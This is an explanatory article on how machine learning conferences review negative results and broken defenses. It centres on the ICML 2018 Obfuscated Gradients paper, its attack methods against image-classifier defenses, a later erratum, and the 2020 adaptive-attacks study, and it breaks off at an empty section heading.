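# How machine learning conferences review negative results, broken defenses and critiques

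## How a conference judges a paper, and what a paper about a failure offers

Machine learning researchers publish much of their most important work at conferences rather than in journals. The three most influential conferences, all held yearly, are NeurIPS (the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems), ICML (the International Conference on Machine Learning) and ICLR (the International Conference on Learning Representations). Each has a main track, which is the general competition for papers, and may also have smaller tracks for datasets or position papers.

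A large share of main-track papers propose a method and show that it does better than earlier ones on a benchmark, a fixed set of test problems used to compare methods. The best result reported so far on a benchmark is called the state of the art. Other papers report a failure. They break a defense that someone else published, show that a method does not do what its inventors claimed, or argue that a common practice rests on a mistake. Such papers can save other researchers much wasted work, and in AI safety they can reveal that a safeguard gives little protection. But they fit awkwardly into a review process where the usual evidence of progress is a better benchmark result.

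### From submission to decision

The three conferences follow broadly similar procedures, and NeurIPS (2026) describes its own in detail in its main track handbook. Authors upload an anonymous paper, with at most nine pages of main text, to OpenReview, the website that runs the reviewing. They also pick a contribution type, such as "Theory" or "Negative Results", which sets how reviewers interpret the review criteria. Reviewers, many of whom have submitted papers of their own, then read the paper without knowing who wrote it. Each writes an assessment, rates the paper from 1 (poor) to 4 (excellent) on four criteria, and gives an overall score from 1 (strong reject) to 6 (strong accept).

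An area chair, a senior reviewer responsible for a batch of papers, weighs these reviews. Since 2026 the area chair at NeurIPS has written a first summary judgment, or meta-review, before the authors reply. It usually lists the objections that the authors must answer to have a chance, and NeurIPS's *Refining the Review Cycle* (2026) describes this list as in effect a promise that they can ignore the others. The authors then answer each review in up to 10,000 characters. They may report new results but may not revise the paper, and the decision is still based on the original submission. The reviewers and the area chair discuss the paper with the authors, then among themselves. The area chair recommends acceptance or rejection, a senior area chair compares decisions across several area chairs, and the program chairs, who run the process, settle the hard cases.

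The scores therefore guide the decision but don't determine it. NeurIPS's *Reflections on the 2025 Review Process from the Program Committee Chairs* (2025) reports that the program chairs accepted some papers that area chairs had defended against the reviewers, and rejected some highly rated papers after area chairs found serious flaws that the reviewers had missed. One persuaded area chair can get an unusual paper accepted even when the reviewers are divided. However, NeurIPS also tells reviewers that chairs only rarely overrule a unanimous assessment.

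In 2025 the NeurIPS main track received 21,575 valid submissions, drew on 20,518 reviewers and accepted 5,290 papers, or 24.52 percent, according to NeurIPS.

Conferences sort accepted papers into ranks. Most are posters, which the authors present standing beside a printed summary of their work. A spotlight is a distinction that in some years comes with a short talk, and an oral is a full talk to an audience. Paper Copilot's *nips statistics*, an unofficial tally, lists 4,515 posters, 683 spotlights and 77 orals at NeurIPS 2025. That is 15 fewer accepted papers than the official total, too small a gap to change the proportions much. About one submission in 280 became an oral. A committee also gives a handful of papers each year an outstanding paper award, called a best paper award at some conferences, which ranks above an oral.

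### The four criteria

NeurIPS reviewers rate papers on quality, clarity, significance and originality, and the reviewing guidelines explain what each means for an ordinary paper (NeurIPS, 2026). Quality concerns soundness, including whether the evidence supports the claims, whether the methods suit the question, and whether the authors are honest about the weaknesses of their work. Clarity concerns the writing, and a superbly written paper gives an expert enough detail to reproduce its results. Significance depends on whether others will use or build on the ideas, whether the paper handles a difficult task better than earlier work did, and whether it advances understanding. Originality covers new methods, new tasks and new insight into existing methods. NeurIPS adds that a paper that provides such insight by evaluating existing methods is equally valuable.

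This wording leaves room for a paper about a failure, but such a paper has more to explain. Suppose one team proposes a new way to train an image classifier and raises accuracy on a popular benchmark from 80 to 82 percent. The method is original because nobody had used it before, and the two extra points are evidence that it improves on earlier work. Now suppose another team finds that a widely used training trick adds nothing once researchers tune the older method with equal care. With no new method to present, this team must establish significance by showing that many people rely on the trick and would work differently without it. To establish originality, it must show that the field did not already suspect the trick was useless. A reviewer who never used the trick may not care, and one who always distrusted it may call the finding well known, which NeurIPS lists as an example of grounds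 for the lowest overall score.

Karl, Kemeter and colleagues (2024) make this complaint in general terms in *Position*, an ICML paper. They argue that performance has become a stand-in for a paper's worth because accuracy is easy to measure, while significance and novelty are hard to gauge. They do not accuse reviewers of ignoring the guidelines. Their argument rests on experience rather than measurement (experiments on reviewers test it more directly), and the four researchers say that some of their own papers were rejected for lack of competitive results.

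They also give reasons to doubt benchmark gains as a stand-in for significance. An analysis of Kaggle contests, which are public prediction competitions, found that the winners' gains were in several cases smaller than the noise in the evaluation. A survey by Roberts and colleagues identified 2,212 studies of machine learning models for detecting COVID-19 or predicting its course, scrutinized the 62 most promising and found no model of any clinical use. So a reviewer can easily answer the form's question about significance by pointing to a benchmark gain, whether or not the gain matters outside the benchmark.

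NeurIPS reminds its area chairs that new approaches cannot match the state of the art at first, and that some papers do not need extensive experiments. This helps papers that present a new idea that still performs poorly, but does less for papers whose whole contribution is to show that an old idea fails. For those papers, NeurIPS added the "Negative Results" contribution type in 2026, with a high bar for significance and originality.

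### Three kinds of paper about a failure

An attack paper breaks one or more published defenses. In image recognition, these defenses usually concern adversarial examples, which are inputs deliberately changed slightly so that a model gets them wrong. Suppose the designers of a defense report a robust accuracy of 60 percent, meaning that their classifier still labels 60 percent of images correctly when an attacker may change each image within a stated limit. A second team finds a better way to search for harmful changes within the same limit and lowers the figure to 5 percent, which shows that the defense was much weaker than its designers believed.

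Researchers can show that a method fails even when no adversary is involved and the method is used under the conditions its inventors intended. Karl and colleagues cite a famous 1994 case, in which Bengio and colleagues examined the training of recurrent neural networks, which process a sequence one step at a time. Training corrects such a network by passing an error signal backward through the steps. The signal can shrink at every step until almost nothing reaches the early ones, a problem called vanishing gradients, and the network then struggles to learn connections between distant parts of the sequence.

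A critique challenges a claim, an explanation or a habit, and the method involved may still work as well as before. Suppose researchers treat a high score on a reading test as proof that a language model understands the passages. A critic removes the passages, leaving only the questions and multiple-choice answers, and finds that the model scores almost as well. The model has not changed, but its score no longer supports the conclusion that it understands the passages.

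All of these concern something that other people already use or believe. Researchers far more often find that their own new idea does not work. Karl and colleagues offer definitions that help to separate the two kinds of failure. In empirical machine learning, they write, the usual null hypothesis (the default assumption that an experiment tries to overturn) is that a proposed method does not predict significantly better than existing methods on a relevant set of problems. A result is positive if the experiment overturns that assumption and negative if it does not. They divide negative results into the "novel method" type, in which a new method does not beat the state of the art, and the "existing method" type, in which a method that the field regards as state of the art performs worse than people expected. The 1994 work on vanishing gradients is of the existing-method type. Karl and colleagues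 believe that existing-method results are better regarded and published more often, though they give no counts.

There are fair reasons for that difference in standing. When a new idea fails to beat older methods, the idea may be bad, but the researchers may also have tuned it poorly, trained it on too little data or made a programming error. Failing to reject the null hypothesis does not show that it is true. Few readers were waiting to learn whether the idea worked, either. When an established method fails, readers can compare the result with a published claim, and the method's users need to know. Karl and colleagues reply that when failures go unpublished, other teams spend time and computing power on the same dead ends. They do not want negative results to make up most of what conferences publish, but they want reviewers to accept a paper on a failed new method when its idea seems likely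 to have enough impact.

Their definitions fit attack papers less well. Breaking a defense is a positive result in the statistical sense, because the experiment overturns the assumption that the defense holds. In broader usage, a negative result is any finding that something does not work, does not hold or cannot be done, which includes attacks and critiques.

### Why attackers and defenders carry different burdens of proof

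The claim behind a defense is a claim about every possible attack within some limit. Write f for the classifier, x for an image, y for its correct label, δ for the change that an attacker makes, and ε for the largest change allowed. The classifier is robust on this image if

f(x + δ) = y for every δ of size at most ε.

To refute this, an attacker needs a single δ within the limit for which f(x + δ) is not y, and anyone can check the refutation by running the classifier once on the altered image. A defender cannot confirm the claim by testing every altered image, because there are too many. A color image of 32 by 32 pixels consists of 3,072 numbers. If an attacker may raise or lower each by up to 8 brightness levels, each number can take up to 17 values. That allows up to 17 to the power of 3,072 altered images, a figure with about 3,780 digits.

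Defenders can run an attack and count the images on which it fails, but that count gives only an upper bound on robust accuracy. If an attack fools the classifier on 400 of 1,000 test images, robust accuracy is at most 60 percent. If a better attack then succeeds on 350 of the remaining 600, it is at most 25 percent. Some defenders avoid this problem by proving mathematically that no change within the permitted size can alter the classifier's answer, but such proofs tend to cover smaller changes or to come with lower accuracy on ordinary images. The rest depend on having tried hard enough to break their own defense, above all with adaptive attacks, which are designed with knowledge of that defense.

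Attack papers have an advantage in review because their central evidence is concrete and easy to verify. Their quality is often easy to judge, provided that the attack stays within the limit the defenders stated. An attack outside that limit does not refute the original claim. A reviewer of a defense paper has to guess what a more determined attacker would find.

Authors who show that a method fails, or who criticize a popular technique, do not always have the advantage that attackers have, and they often have more to prove than the technique's supporters. The usual claim is that a technique helps in typical conditions, which a single counterexample does not refute. A critic who denies it has to test many conditions and tune the technique fairly in each. Supporters can still reply that the critic chose the wrong settings, much as an attacker can always say that the defender did not try the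 right attack.

### Which reviews the public can read

Outsiders can see how reviewers received a paper only if the conference publishes its reviews. ICLR publishes reviews and decisions on OpenReview for both accepted and rejected papers, which makes it the best source on papers that reviewers turned down. For 2026, NeurIPS promises to publish the reviews, meta-reviews and discussion with authors for every accepted paper, but for a rejected paper only if its authors opt in within two weeks. NeurIPS published reviews in some earlier years too. Since the rejected papers are mostly missing, the NeurIPS record can show what reviewers praised in a successful attack or critique, but not how often reviewers reject such papers.

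The public review record at NeurIPS leaves out the private discussion between reviewers and the area chair. In 2025 the program chairs reported that some reviewers raised their scores just to end a long argument with the authors, then stayed silent or critical in private. A higher score after the authors' reply may therefore reflect fatigue rather than persuasion.

The scores from ICLR 2026 need a different caution, because they leave out any effect of authors' replies. During the discussion period, someone exploited a flaw in OpenReview and released the identities of authors, reviewers and area chairs for many submissions. ICLR (2026) reported that attempts at collusion, threats and harassment followed. The organizers restored all scores to what they were before the replies, froze the discussion and assigned new area chairs, who had to infer how the discussion would have ended. ICLR found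 that acceptances still followed reviewers' opinions about as closely as in earlier years.

No public set of reviews seems to exist for ICML 2018. Readers can still see the published papers, the awards and other researchers' responses, but they mostly cannot find out what doubts the reviewers raised or which arguments settled them.

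## Obfuscated gradients: the ICML 2018 best paper that broke seven defenses

Early in 2018, ICLR announced the papers accepted for that year's conference, thirteen of which concerned defenses against adversarial examples. Within days, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) posted *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, which re-tested nine of the thirteen. It reported that seven of the nine owed their apparent strength to the same flaw, obfuscated gradients. New attacks defeated six of the seven completely and the other in part. These results were public before the defense teams presented their work in Vancouver on 30 April.

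ICML accepted the re-test for its July conference in Stockholm and, on 28 June, gave it a best-paper award. According to Synced's *ICML 2018 Announces Best Paper Awards* (2018), the committee chose from more than 600 accepted papers. The only other winner on ICML's award list (2018) was a paper on fairness in machine learning.

### How an attacker follows the gradient

Most attacks on image classifiers share one calculation. Researchers measure a classifier's error on an image with a number called the loss, which grows as the classifier gives less weight to the correct label. The gradient of the loss is a list with one entry for each number in the image. Each entry tells how fast the loss would rise if that number went up a little. An attacker who knows the network's internals, known as a white-box attacker, can compute this list and shift every pixel in the direction that raises the loss:

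new x = x + α · sign(gradient of the loss at x)

Here α is a small step size, and "sign" means that the attacker uses only whether each entry is positive or negative. If a step moves a pixel more than the permitted limit ε from its original value, the attacker moves it back to the limit. Many such steps will usually fool an undefended network. The fast gradient sign method, a quicker but weaker attack, takes a single step.

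Software computes the gradient in two passes. The forward pass runs the image through the network's layers to obtain the loss. The backward pass goes from the last layer to the first, multiplying the layers' slopes together according to the chain rule. Because the slopes are multiplied, one faulty layer can ruin the whole gradient.

A defense masks the gradient if it disrupts the gradient calculation that attacks use but doesn't remove the images that fool the model. A standard attack then fails, and the defense's designers report high robust accuracy, although a better search would still find those images. Researchers knew about gradient masking before 2018. Athalye and colleagues use "obfuscated gradients" for one kind of masking, which they found in several forms.

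A toy case shows the effect. Suppose an image consists of a single pixel with the value 0.52, on a scale from 0 to 1, and an attacker may change it by at most 0.05. The defense rounds the pixel to the nearest tenth, which gives 0.5. The classifier then computes

score = 10 × (0.55 − rounded pixel)

and answers "cat" if the score is positive and "dog" if it is negative. The score here is 10 × 0.05 = 0.5, so the classifier answers "cat", which is correct. The attacker wants a score below zero.

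The backward pass multiplies two slopes. The score has a slope of −10 with respect to the rounded pixel. The rounded pixel has a slope of 0 with respect to the original pixel, because 0.519 and 0.521 both round to 0.5. The product is 0, so the attacker gets no direction, and the pixel stays at 0.52 however many steps the attack runs. A designer who tried this attack would count the image as safe.

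But rounding changes a value only slightly, so the attacker can treat the rounding step, in the backward pass alone, as the identity function, which returns its input unchanged and has a slope of 1. The product becomes −10 × 1 = −10, so brightening the pixel should lower the score. A step of 0.02 takes the pixel to 0.54, which still rounds to 0.5. A second step takes it to 0.56, which rounds to 0.6, and the score falls to 10 × (0.55 − 0.6) = −0.5. The classifier now outputs "dog" after a total change of 0.04, which is inside the limit. The forward pass used the real rounding step throughout, so the wrong answer comes from the defended classifier itself.

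### Three faults and the remedy for each

Rounding is an example of what Athalye and colleagues call shattered gradients, where some step in the defense has no slope or a misleading one. Their remedy, Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation (BPDA), generalizes the trick from the toy case. The attacker keeps the true step f in the forward pass and replaces it in the backward pass with a similar function g that has a usable slope. The resulting gradient is slightly wrong, but over many iterations it often still leads to an adversarial image. Many defenses try to clean an image and return something close to the original, so for these g can be the identity function.

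A defense can shatter gradients as a side effect. In *Thermometer Encoding*, Buckman, Roy and colleagues (2018) replaced each pixel value with a row of ones and zeros that fills up like a thermometer. With ten levels, the value 0.66 becomes 1111110000. They wanted the network to respond less linearly to its input because, according to one theory, excessive linearity caused adversarial examples. The encoding also shatters gradients, because it jumps from one row to the next with no slope in between. To attack the defense, Athalye and colleagues replaced the jumps with short ramps in the backward pass.

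Stochastic gradients arise when a defense makes random choices each time it classifies an image. A step computed for one random draw may not work when the classifier makes another. Attackers can overcome this with Expectation over Transformation (EOT), which Athalye had developed with other colleagues in 2017. The attacker computes the gradient under several draws and follows the average. If the gradient entries for one pixel under five draws are 3, −2, 4, −1 and 1, a single draw could point either way, but the average of 1 shows that raising the pixel tends to help. The method works because the gradient of an average equals the average of the gradients.

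Some defenses run a long loop on the image before classifying it, which effectively adds a very deep stack of layers. The gradient can then vanish or explode. Fifty rounds that each multiply it by 0.5 shrink it to about 0.000000000000001 of its original size, while fifty rounds at 1.5 make it over 600 million times larger. An attacker can sometimes avoid the loop by reparameterization, which means describing images in terms of another variable. Suppose the loop moves every image to the nearest point in some set of "clean" images. The attacker finds a function h that turns any input z into a point already in that set. The loop would leave h(z) unchanged, so the attacker can search over z without computing a gradient through the loop.

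### Nine defenses, tested on their designers' terms

Athalye and colleagues examined every ICLR 2018 defense whose designers claimed, on the basis of experiments rather than a mathematical proof, that it withstood a white-box attacker. Nine of the thirteen defense papers qualified, and seven of the nine defenses were broken. Because the researchers did not pick easy targets, seven out of nine is a failure rate for that year's defenses of this kind at a leading conference.

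They also kept to the conditions the designers had set. For most of the defenses tested on CIFAR-10, a collection of small images in ten classes, this meant each color value could change by at most 0.031 on a scale from 0 to 1, or about 8 of the 255 brightness steps. The other collections were ImageNet, which has larger photographs in a thousand classes, and MNIST, which has handwritten digits.

| Defense | What spoiled the gradient | Images | Accuracy left under the new attack |
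|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding | Shattering | CIFAR-10 | 0% (defense alone) |
| Local intrinsic dimensionality | Shattering | CIFAR-10 | 5% |
| Input transformations | Shattering and randomness | ImageNet | 0% (defense alone) |
| Stochastic activation pruning | Randomness | CIFAR-10 | 0% |
| Random resizing and padding | Randomness | ImageNet | 0% (defense alone) |
| PixelDefend | Long computation | CIFAR-10 | 9% (defense alone) |
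| Defense-GAN | Long computation | MNIST | 55% |
| Adversarial training | Nothing found | CIFAR-10 | 47% |
| Cascade adversarial training | Nothing found | CIFAR-10 | 15% |

Someone guessing at random would get about 10 percent on CIFAR-10, so 5 and 9 percent are no better than chance.

In two cases, the designers had presented what hindered the attacker as the defense's strength. In *Countering Adversarial Images Using Input Transformations* (2018), Guo, Rana and colleagues compressed images or rebuilt them from patches before classifying them. They wrote that the strength of their best transformations "lies in their non-differentiable nature and their inherent randomness." BPDA handles the first property and EOT the second. The strongest versions had kept over 60 percent accuracy in the designers' tests. Athalye and colleagues reproduced that result, then reduced accuracy to 0 percent with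 the smallest change to the images that Guo and colleagues had considered.

Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *Mitigating Adversarial Effects Through Randomization*, enlarged each image by a random amount and placed it at a random position in a frame, which gave 12,528 possible patterns per image. In one test, a strong iterative attack on the plain Inception-v3 network cut that network's accuracy to 0 percent, while the randomized version classified 96.9 percent of the same altered images correctly. That attack did not account for the randomization. Xie and colleagues also tested attackers who knew about it and prepared for a small, fixed set of patterns. They acknowledged that an attacker who considered all the patterns would be stronger, but dismissed this as "computationally impossible."

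Athalye and colleagues did not need to consider all 12,528 patterns, because they sampled new ones during the attack and averaged the gradients. The strongest earlier attack had reduced Inception-v3 to 32.8 percent accuracy. Theirs reduced it to 0.0 percent, even though they counted an attack as successful only if the classifier was wrong ten times out of ten. They also argued that a defense is not more robust just because attacking it takes ten seconds instead of one.

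### What the 0, 9 and 55 percent figures leave out

The entries marked "defense alone" need care because their designers also proposed combining the method with adversarial training, in which researchers generate adversarial examples while the network is learning and train it to classify them correctly. Buckman and colleagues used such a combination to report a rise in the state of the art on CIFAR-10 from 50.00 to 79.16 percent. Athalye and colleagues reproduced roughly 80 percent with the designers' attack, but their own attack lowered the combination to 30 percent. That was worse than the roughly 50 percent for adversarial training alone, the method Buckman and colleagues had set out to improve.

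They report a similar finding for PixelDefend. This defense uses a generative model, which is trained to judge how likely an image is, to shift a suspicious image toward a more likely one. Song and colleagues claimed 46 percent accuracy under attack for an ordinary classifier behind this filter, and BPDA cut that to 9 percent. With an adversarially trained classifier, the filter added no robustness beyond what the training gave.

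There is less evidence about the other combinations. In their ICML slides, Athalye and colleagues answer "Not usually" to the question of whether they tried each defense with adversarial training. This gap matters most for random resizing and padding, which Xie and colleagues had combined with an adversarially trained network in a public competition, placing second among 107 defense teams. The 0 percent in the table is for the defense on an ordinary network.

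Defense-GAN is the partially broken defense in the verdict "six completely, one partially." It uses a generator, a network trained to produce realistic digits, and replaces each incoming image with the closest digit that the generator can make. Athalye and colleagues showed that the generator can itself produce adversarial examples, with changes that are on average only 1.46 times as large as those needed to fool an undefended classifier. A defense that always found the exact closest digit would leave such an image unchanged, and the classifier would then misclassify it, so the principle behind Defense-GAN gives no protection.

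However, the actual program finds the closest digit only approximately. This shifts the attacker's image slightly, which is often enough to undo the attack. Athalye and colleagues instead used BPDA, which succeeded on 45 percent of images and reduced the defense's accuracy to 55 percent. In practice, the defense was protected by an imprecise search, which its designers had never given as the reason it should work.

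The local intrinsic dimensionality entry is doubtful for a different reason. Ma and colleagues had studied a measure of how an image's neighbors are spread around it, and found that adversarial examples score higher than normal images. They told Athalye and colleagues that they did not intend the measure as a defense. Athalye and colleagues tested it as one, and the detector passed 97 percent of a certain kind of adversarial example as normal, against 98 percent of untouched images. The result is a useful warning, but it refutes a claim that Ma and colleagues say they did not make. Without this paper, the strict count of broken defenses is five.

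A defense could survive the re-test without being strong. Athalye and colleagues could not lower the accuracy reported for adversarial training, by Madry and colleagues, or for its cascade variant, by Na and colleagues. Yet when perturbations were limited to 0.015, half the usual size, the cascade variant kept only about 16 percent accuracy, while ordinary adversarial training kept over 70 percent. The cascade variant's reported figure held up because Na and colleagues had run a strong attack on their own method and published the poor result.

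### The defenders' answers, and a mistake in the re-test

Athalye and colleagues showed their results to the designers of the defenses. In the paper, they thank six designers by name, from the teams behind five of the seven defenses, for discussing the results. The footnotes include some of the designers' replies. One was that local intrinsic dimensionality was not a defense. Another, from the team behind the input transformations, was that the patch-rebuilding method might hold up better against an attacker who does not know exactly how it chooses its patches. Athalye and colleagues agreed that this was possible, in which case the 0 percent for that defense holds only against an attacker with full knowledge.

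The re-test of stochastic activation pruning contained an error, and the paper's acknowledgments list nobody from the team behind that defense. In *Stochastic Activation Pruning for Robust Adversarial Defense*, Dhillon, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues (2018) switched off a random part of each layer every time the network ran. The program draws neurons at random, favoring those with strong signals, sets to zero any it never draws, and scales up the rest to compensate. Dhillon and colleagues ran the network several times on each image and averaged the outputs.

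Two years later, Dhillon joined Carlini to publish a correction. Dhillon and Carlini (2020), in *Erratum Concerning the Obfuscated Gradients Attack on Stochastic Activation Pruning*, explain that the re-test had left out the averaging. A single noisy run gives worse answers on ordinary images. To get back to the accuracy of about 83 percent that the designers had reported, Carlini had doubled the number of draws per layer, which made the defense weaker. The chance that the program keeps a neuron is

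q = 1 − (1 − p)^r

where p is the chance of picking it on one draw and r is the number of draws. Take a layer of 1,000 neurons and one with an average signal, so that p is 0.001. With the intended 1,000 draws, the program keeps it about 63 percent of the time. With 2,000 draws the figure is about 86 percent. The version that Carlini attacked switched off far fewer neurons, so it behaved more like the undefended network.

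The 2018 attack failed against the correct version. It tried to make the classifier give a particular wrong answer, and it succeeded on fewer than half of the images even after more than 10,000 steps. Dhillon and Carlini then made adversarial examples on the undefended network and tested them on the defended one, where they succeeded 70 percent of the time. An attack that ignored the defense had beaten one designed for it, which suggested that the defense was hiding the gradient rather than removing the weakness. When they changed the attack to keep the pruning in the forward pass and skip it in the backward pass, the classifier's accuracy fell to 0.1 percent.

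The conclusion about the defense was right, but the published evidence for it was wrong for more than two years. Carlini took sole responsibility. He and Dhillon add that the need for a different setting should have been a warning, and that they found the error only because both teams had released their code. The ICML slides had included a caveat that the re-test might contain mistakes, with a pointer to the public code for that reason.

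The paper by Guo and colleagues remains in the ICLR proceedings, and ICLR's website still lists the papers by Xie and colleagues and Buckman and colleagues with their original abstracts. The thermometer encoding abstract still claims state-of-the-art results. The refutation did not change the papers' standing at ICLR. It appears in ICML's proceedings, so readers have to know to look for it.

### Signs that a defense is hiding its gradient

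ICLR's reviewers had not waved through careless work. Athalye and colleagues judged that most of the defense papers made a serious effort at evaluation and gave it about half their space. The trouble, as they saw it, was that the designers evaluated security much as one measures ordinary accuracy, with a fixed set of attacks in the role of a fixed set of test images. To help designers and reviewers notice the problem, they listed five behaviors that suggest an obfuscated gradient:

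- One-step attacks do better than iterative ones. Extra steps should help an attacker, so if they hurt, the gradient is leading the attack astray.
- Black-box attacks, which use no knowledge of the defended network's internals, do better than white-box attacks. Extra knowledge should not hurt either.
- Attacks without any limit on the size of the change fail on some images. An attacker who may change everything could simply substitute a different picture, so a failure means that the search got stuck.
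- Random guessing within the limit finds adversarial examples that the gradient attack misses.
- A larger limit does not bring more success.

A reviewer with this list could have spotted flaws in several of the defenses from the results their designers reported. For thermometer encoding combined with adversarial training, a black-box attack had left 67 percent accuracy, compared with 80 percent for the white-box attack. Attacks with no limit on perturbation size had succeeded on under 5 percent of images against the strongest version of Defense-GAN, and had never succeeded against local intrinsic dimensionality.

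The list became popular, and researchers began to treat the absence of all five signs as proof that a new defense's robustness was real. In *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) cite eight papers that did this. Their counterexample is parametric noise injection, which adds random noise inside a network and which its designers had reported passes all five checks. Popovic and colleagues trained ResNet-50, a common image classifier, on 100 ImageNet classes with and without the noise, using adversarial training in both cases, and allowed changes of up to 4 brightness steps.

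Under a ten-step attack, the network without noise kept 50.94 percent accuracy and one version with noise kept 60.60 percent, an apparent gain of nearly ten points. When the attacker averaged gradients over 25 draws of the noise, the noisy network fell to 44.50 percent, below the plain one. All five noise designs tested on this network followed the same pattern under the ten-step attack, as did three more on a different kind of network trained on all 1,000 classes, though by smaller margins.

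This shows that passing the checklist does not prove a defense sound. Athalye and colleagues had cautioned that the signs might not cover every case. The signs are still useful, because any that appear need explaining. With stochastic activation pruning, a black-box attack beat the white-box one, which led directly to the repaired attack. Popovic and colleagues suggest adding EOT to the checklist, but warn that the checklist would still miss some cases.

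### What earned the award

The paper's reviews are not public and ICML's award list gives no reasons, so any explanation of why the paper won is an inference from the paper and from what came before and after it.

The number of broken defenses probably does not explain the award. In 2017 Carlini and Wagner broke ten methods for detecting adversarial examples, but their paper appeared at AISec, a workshop on AI and security, and received nothing like the same recognition. This does not prove that ICML would have rejected the earlier paper, since authors choose where to send their work.

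The attack tools are a better candidate, and they have lasted. Popovic and colleagues used EOT in 2022, and Dhillon and Carlini needed BPDA to repair the attack on stochastic activation pruning. EOT had already been published, though, and treating a step as the identity in the backward pass goes back at least to a 2013 paper by Bengio and colleagues on training networks with random or stepwise units. The advance was to generalize this trick and show that it worked on defenses that researchers took seriously.

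The shared explanation for the failures seems to have mattered most. It gives the paper its title, and the abstract of *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* begins with it and reaches the broken defenses only at the end. In their slides, Athalye and colleagues also address the objection that this is just gradient masking, an effect the field already knew. They reply that if it were, they would not have found it in seven of nine defenses. They could argue from how common the problem was only because they had tested a whole year's papers and not a selection. Designers could look for this shared fault in their own work, but they would have learned little about the next defense from seven unrelated bugs.

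They also gave two talks at ICML, and the second, according to its subtitle, included advice on how to evaluate defenses. A reviewer who doubted the value of breaking defenses could still count the advice, the checklist and the released code as contributions.

Not all designers took the advice. Carlini (2020) recounts in *Are adversarial example defenses improving?* that by February 2020 he and three colleagues had spent two months breaking thirteen more defenses.

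## Later attacks on published defenses, and one that had to be corrected

Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) described those thirteen broken defenses in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, which NeurIPS accepted for its 2020 conference. By then few researchers were surprised when a published defense did not work, so a paper that broke thirteen more had to give reviewers another reason to be interested.

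Tramèr and colleagues report that almost no designers tested their defenses against adaptive attacks in 2017, a third did so in 2018, and nearly all did by 2020. Designers seemed to have followed the advice from 2018, so the team asked whether the better-tested defenses were robust. None of the thirteen they tested kept the accuracy that its designers had reported.

### How far the thirteen fell

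Tramèr and colleagues chose defenses accepted at ICLR, ICML or NeurIPS, aiming for each to illustrate a different idea. They reported on every defense they had picked at the start, including a few that turned out to fail in similar ways, so they did not hide any that resisted. But they picked for variety, whereas the 2018 re-test had covered all the eligible papers from one year of one conference. The failure of all thirteen defenses therefore shows that many kinds of defense were failing, but it doesn't give a failure rate.

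Six of the results on CIFAR-10 are easy to compare:

| Defense | Largest change to a color value (scale 0 to 1) | Accuracy under the earlier attack | Accuracy under the new attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error-correcting codes | 0.031 | 57% | under 5% |
| k-Winners-Take-All, with adversarial training | 0.031 | 50.0% | 0.16% |
| Ensemble diversity | 0.01 | 48.4% | 0% |
| Mixup inference | 0.031 | about 57% | 43.9% |
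| ME-Net, with adversarial training | 0.031 | 50% | 32% |
| Asymmetrical adversarial training (generative version) | 0.031 | 55% | 37% |

The results in the last three rows are worse than they look. Mixup inference blends each image with others before classifying it and averages the answers. The underlying network keeps 42.5 percent accuracy without blending, so the defense added about one point, not the nearly fifteen originally measured. ME-Net deletes random pixels and reconstructs the image from the rest. It ended at 32 percent, while the same kind of network keeps over 40 percent with adversarial training alone, so the defense made the network easier to fool. The generative version of asymmetrical training also ended below ordinary adversarial training. Tramèr and colleagues wanted to show that the original tests had missed stronger attacks, not to bring accuracy to zero.

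Other defenses need a different measure. One flags suspicious images. Its designers had reported that it caught 71.4 percent of attacks, but it caught none of the new ones. Another detects altered recordings in speech recognition. To make the program transcribe a chosen phrase, an attacker typically had to change a recording by 41 units on a scale of 65,536 without the defense, and by 46 with it.

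Tramèr and colleagues write in their abstract that they broke the thirteen defenses even though the designers had attempted adaptive evaluations. But in the case studies, they found no explicit adaptive evaluation in three of the defense papers, one on compressing images, one on a new training loss, and one on combining networks of different numerical precision. So at most ten of the thirteen cases support their main point, that designers who try to attack their own defense often do it badly.

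### Showing the work

Earlier attack papers, including Carlini's own, mostly presented the attack that finally succeeded, so readers could not tell how the attackers had found it or what they had tried before. Tramèr and colleagues suspected that this had led designers to test a new defense with the attack that had broken the last one, without working out what the new one required.

They therefore presented the process as their contribution. For each defense, they explained how it works and invited the reader to stop and think of an attack. They then gave the guesses they had formed from reading the paper and the code, described what they tried, and ended with lessons and exercises. They kept to the order in which things happened, without tidying the story afterward.

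Ensemble diversity is a good example of a defense that took little to break. Pang and colleagues had trained several networks together and rewarded them for disagreeing about the wrong answers, hoping that no single altered image would fool them all. They tested the defense with several attacks, including three very similar iterative ones that each took ten steps of one tenth of the permitted change. With those settings, a pixel reaches the edge of its permitted range only if all ten steps push it the same way.

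Tramèr and colleagues started from the designers' own test code and tripled the step size, which lowered accuracy from 48 percent to 26. Accuracy fell to 20 percent with 50 steps and to 10 percent with 250, after which more steps made no difference. Better settings for a standard attack had by then removed about four fifths of the reported robustness. Making three attempts on each image lowered accuracy to 7 percent. They then switched to a different kind of attack, which starts from a badly distorted image and works back toward the original. It lowered accuracy to 5 percent, and to zero after a few repetitions.

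The asymmetrical training defense took more thought to attack. Tramèr and colleagues wrote that its designers, Yin and colleagues, seemed to have done everything right, and at first expected the defense to withstand their attacks. It has one detector for each class, which scores how well an image fits that class. The generative version picks the class whose detector gives the highest score. Yin and colleagues attacked their own defense by searching for changes to an image that would raise the highest score among the wrong classes.

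An attack that aims to raise the highest wrong score can use up its whole allowed change to an image without changing the classifier's answer. If a picture of a cat scores 5 for "cat", 3 for "dog" and 2 for "ship", raising all three scores by 4 lifts the highest wrong score from 3 to 7, but "cat" still has the highest score at 9. Tramèr and colleagues instead designed their attack to push the score of one chosen wrong class above all the others, tried each wrong class in turn, and reduced accuracy from 55 percent to 37 percent.

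k-Winners-Take-All also reflects badly on reviewers. ICLR accepted the paper two years after *Obfuscated Gradients* had described a hidden gradient as a flaw, yet Xiao and colleagues had designed their network to make its gradient useless to an attacker. The network keeps only the strongest signals in each layer and sets the rest to zero, so a tiny change to the image switches many signals on or off and makes the gradient jump. Tramèr and colleagues smoothed out the jumps by averaging the gradient over 20,000 slightly altered copies of the image, and their attack reduced the network's accuracy to 0.16 percent.

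They said they had needed no new tools for this work, and that the problem was how designers used existing ones. Before submitting, they wrote to the designers of all thirteen defenses and offered to share code or altered images. One team never answered, and the other twelve acknowledged that the attacks worked.

### What the NeurIPS reviewers doubted

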